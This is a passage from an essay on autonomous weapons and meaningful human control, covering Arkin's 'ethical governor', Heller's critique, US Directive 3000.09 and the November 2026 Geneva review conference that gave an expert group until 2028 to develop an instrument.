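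It is odd to defend human judgment with a story in which it failed. Ramos met the tracing condition about as well as anybody could, since he knew his men, their weapons and what his order might do. So meaningful human control doesn't always prevent disasters. He probably deserves little blame for the order, given how much evidence supported it, and he deserves praise for owning up to it at once.

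Ramos's argument about the child combines two claims. The first is that a machine will misread the scene more often than a soldier, which is an empirical claim and could stop being true. The second is that even a machine's correct reading wouldn't be judgment. If a machine could read streets better than Rangers do, only the second claim would remain, and Ramos would have to explain why the child's parents should still prefer the Ranger.

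### The case for the machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin put that challenge most forcefully in the late 2000s. He argued that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, and that it doesn't panic or take revenge for a dead friend. He pointed to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating them. Arkin thought robots might eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he never claimed they would be perfect.

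To this end he designed an "ethical governor", a part of the robot's software that checks every proposed attack against the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks it unless both permit it. But the laws of war require very different kinds of decision. Attackers may aim at combatants but not at civilians, and there is a fact about whether the baker is a combatant, even if nobody can find it out in time. An attack is also unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and there is no rule for how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. That is much more like the hardship case. Most of the decision lies in putting numbers on the harm and the advantage, which somebody must do before a governor can compare them.

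In 2023 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller made a newer version of the case, arguing that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who reasons calmly and feels compassion, when real soldiers are often frightened, biased and exhausted. This is a fair complaint. By the tracking condition, a soldier in a rage may do worse than Arkin's robot, because nothing a prisoner says or does will get through to him. A critic can reply that we are entitled to demand better of the soldier and to blame him when he falls short.

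Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 20 civilians in every 1,000 engagements and machines would wrongly kill 12. Using soldiers would then mean eight more deaths, and it would be hard to tell the victims' families that their relatives had to die so that the decisions could have moral merit. Even Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who think an army has a reason to prefer well-motivated soldiers, accept that saving civilians could outweigh that reason. Sparrow would still object that nobody could be held responsible for the 12 deaths the machines caused, but an army could reduce that problem by keeping a commander who meets the tracing condition.

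These numbers are invented, and nobody has published field evidence good enough to replace them. They also depend on the number of engagements staying the same. Schwarz wants people to ask whether what they are doing now will lead to a more violent future. That could happen even if Arkin's machines broke the law less often per engagement. If the machines were cheap and risked no soldiers' lives, an army might fight 2,000 engagements instead of 1,000, and the machines would wrongly kill 24 civilians where the soldiers would have killed 20.

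### American policy

Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials have to review most of them before development and again before the armed forces use them.

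American diplomats have explained that human judgment, in this sense, requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who studies an area, finds no civilians there and sends in a weapon for an hour could meet this standard without seeing a target. The standard is stricter than it may sound, since the commander may exercise more judgment in studying the area than Nina does in her whole shift. It is also fairly close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind.

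The directive is weaker on operators like Nina. It generally exempts from senior review any weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Adding an operator who approves everything in twenty seconds could therefore exempt a weapon from that review, even though she makes little difference to whom it kills.

### Geneva, November 2026

Countries have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. A group of governmental experts did most of the recent work. The United Nations' *Final report* records that countries renewed the group's mandate in 2023 without deciding what kind of instrument should result. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report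 by consensus on 4 September 2026.

That report set out possible elements of an instrument, and campaigners wanted the convention's review conference, which meets only every five years, to turn them into a treaty. Human Rights Watch and its allies asked for one year of negotiations on a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The United Nations and the Red Cross also jointly appealed for negotiations, and UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* reports their warning that accountability for lethal decisions could become increasingly difficult to establish.

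The conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), it gave the expert group two years, until late 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The group could recommend a binding protocol, but the conference didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, confirmed the timetable and called the outcome a significant achievement, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

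The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Africanews reports that around 100 countries had backed regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block a binding protocol in 2028 as they blocked the mandate to negotiate one in 2026.
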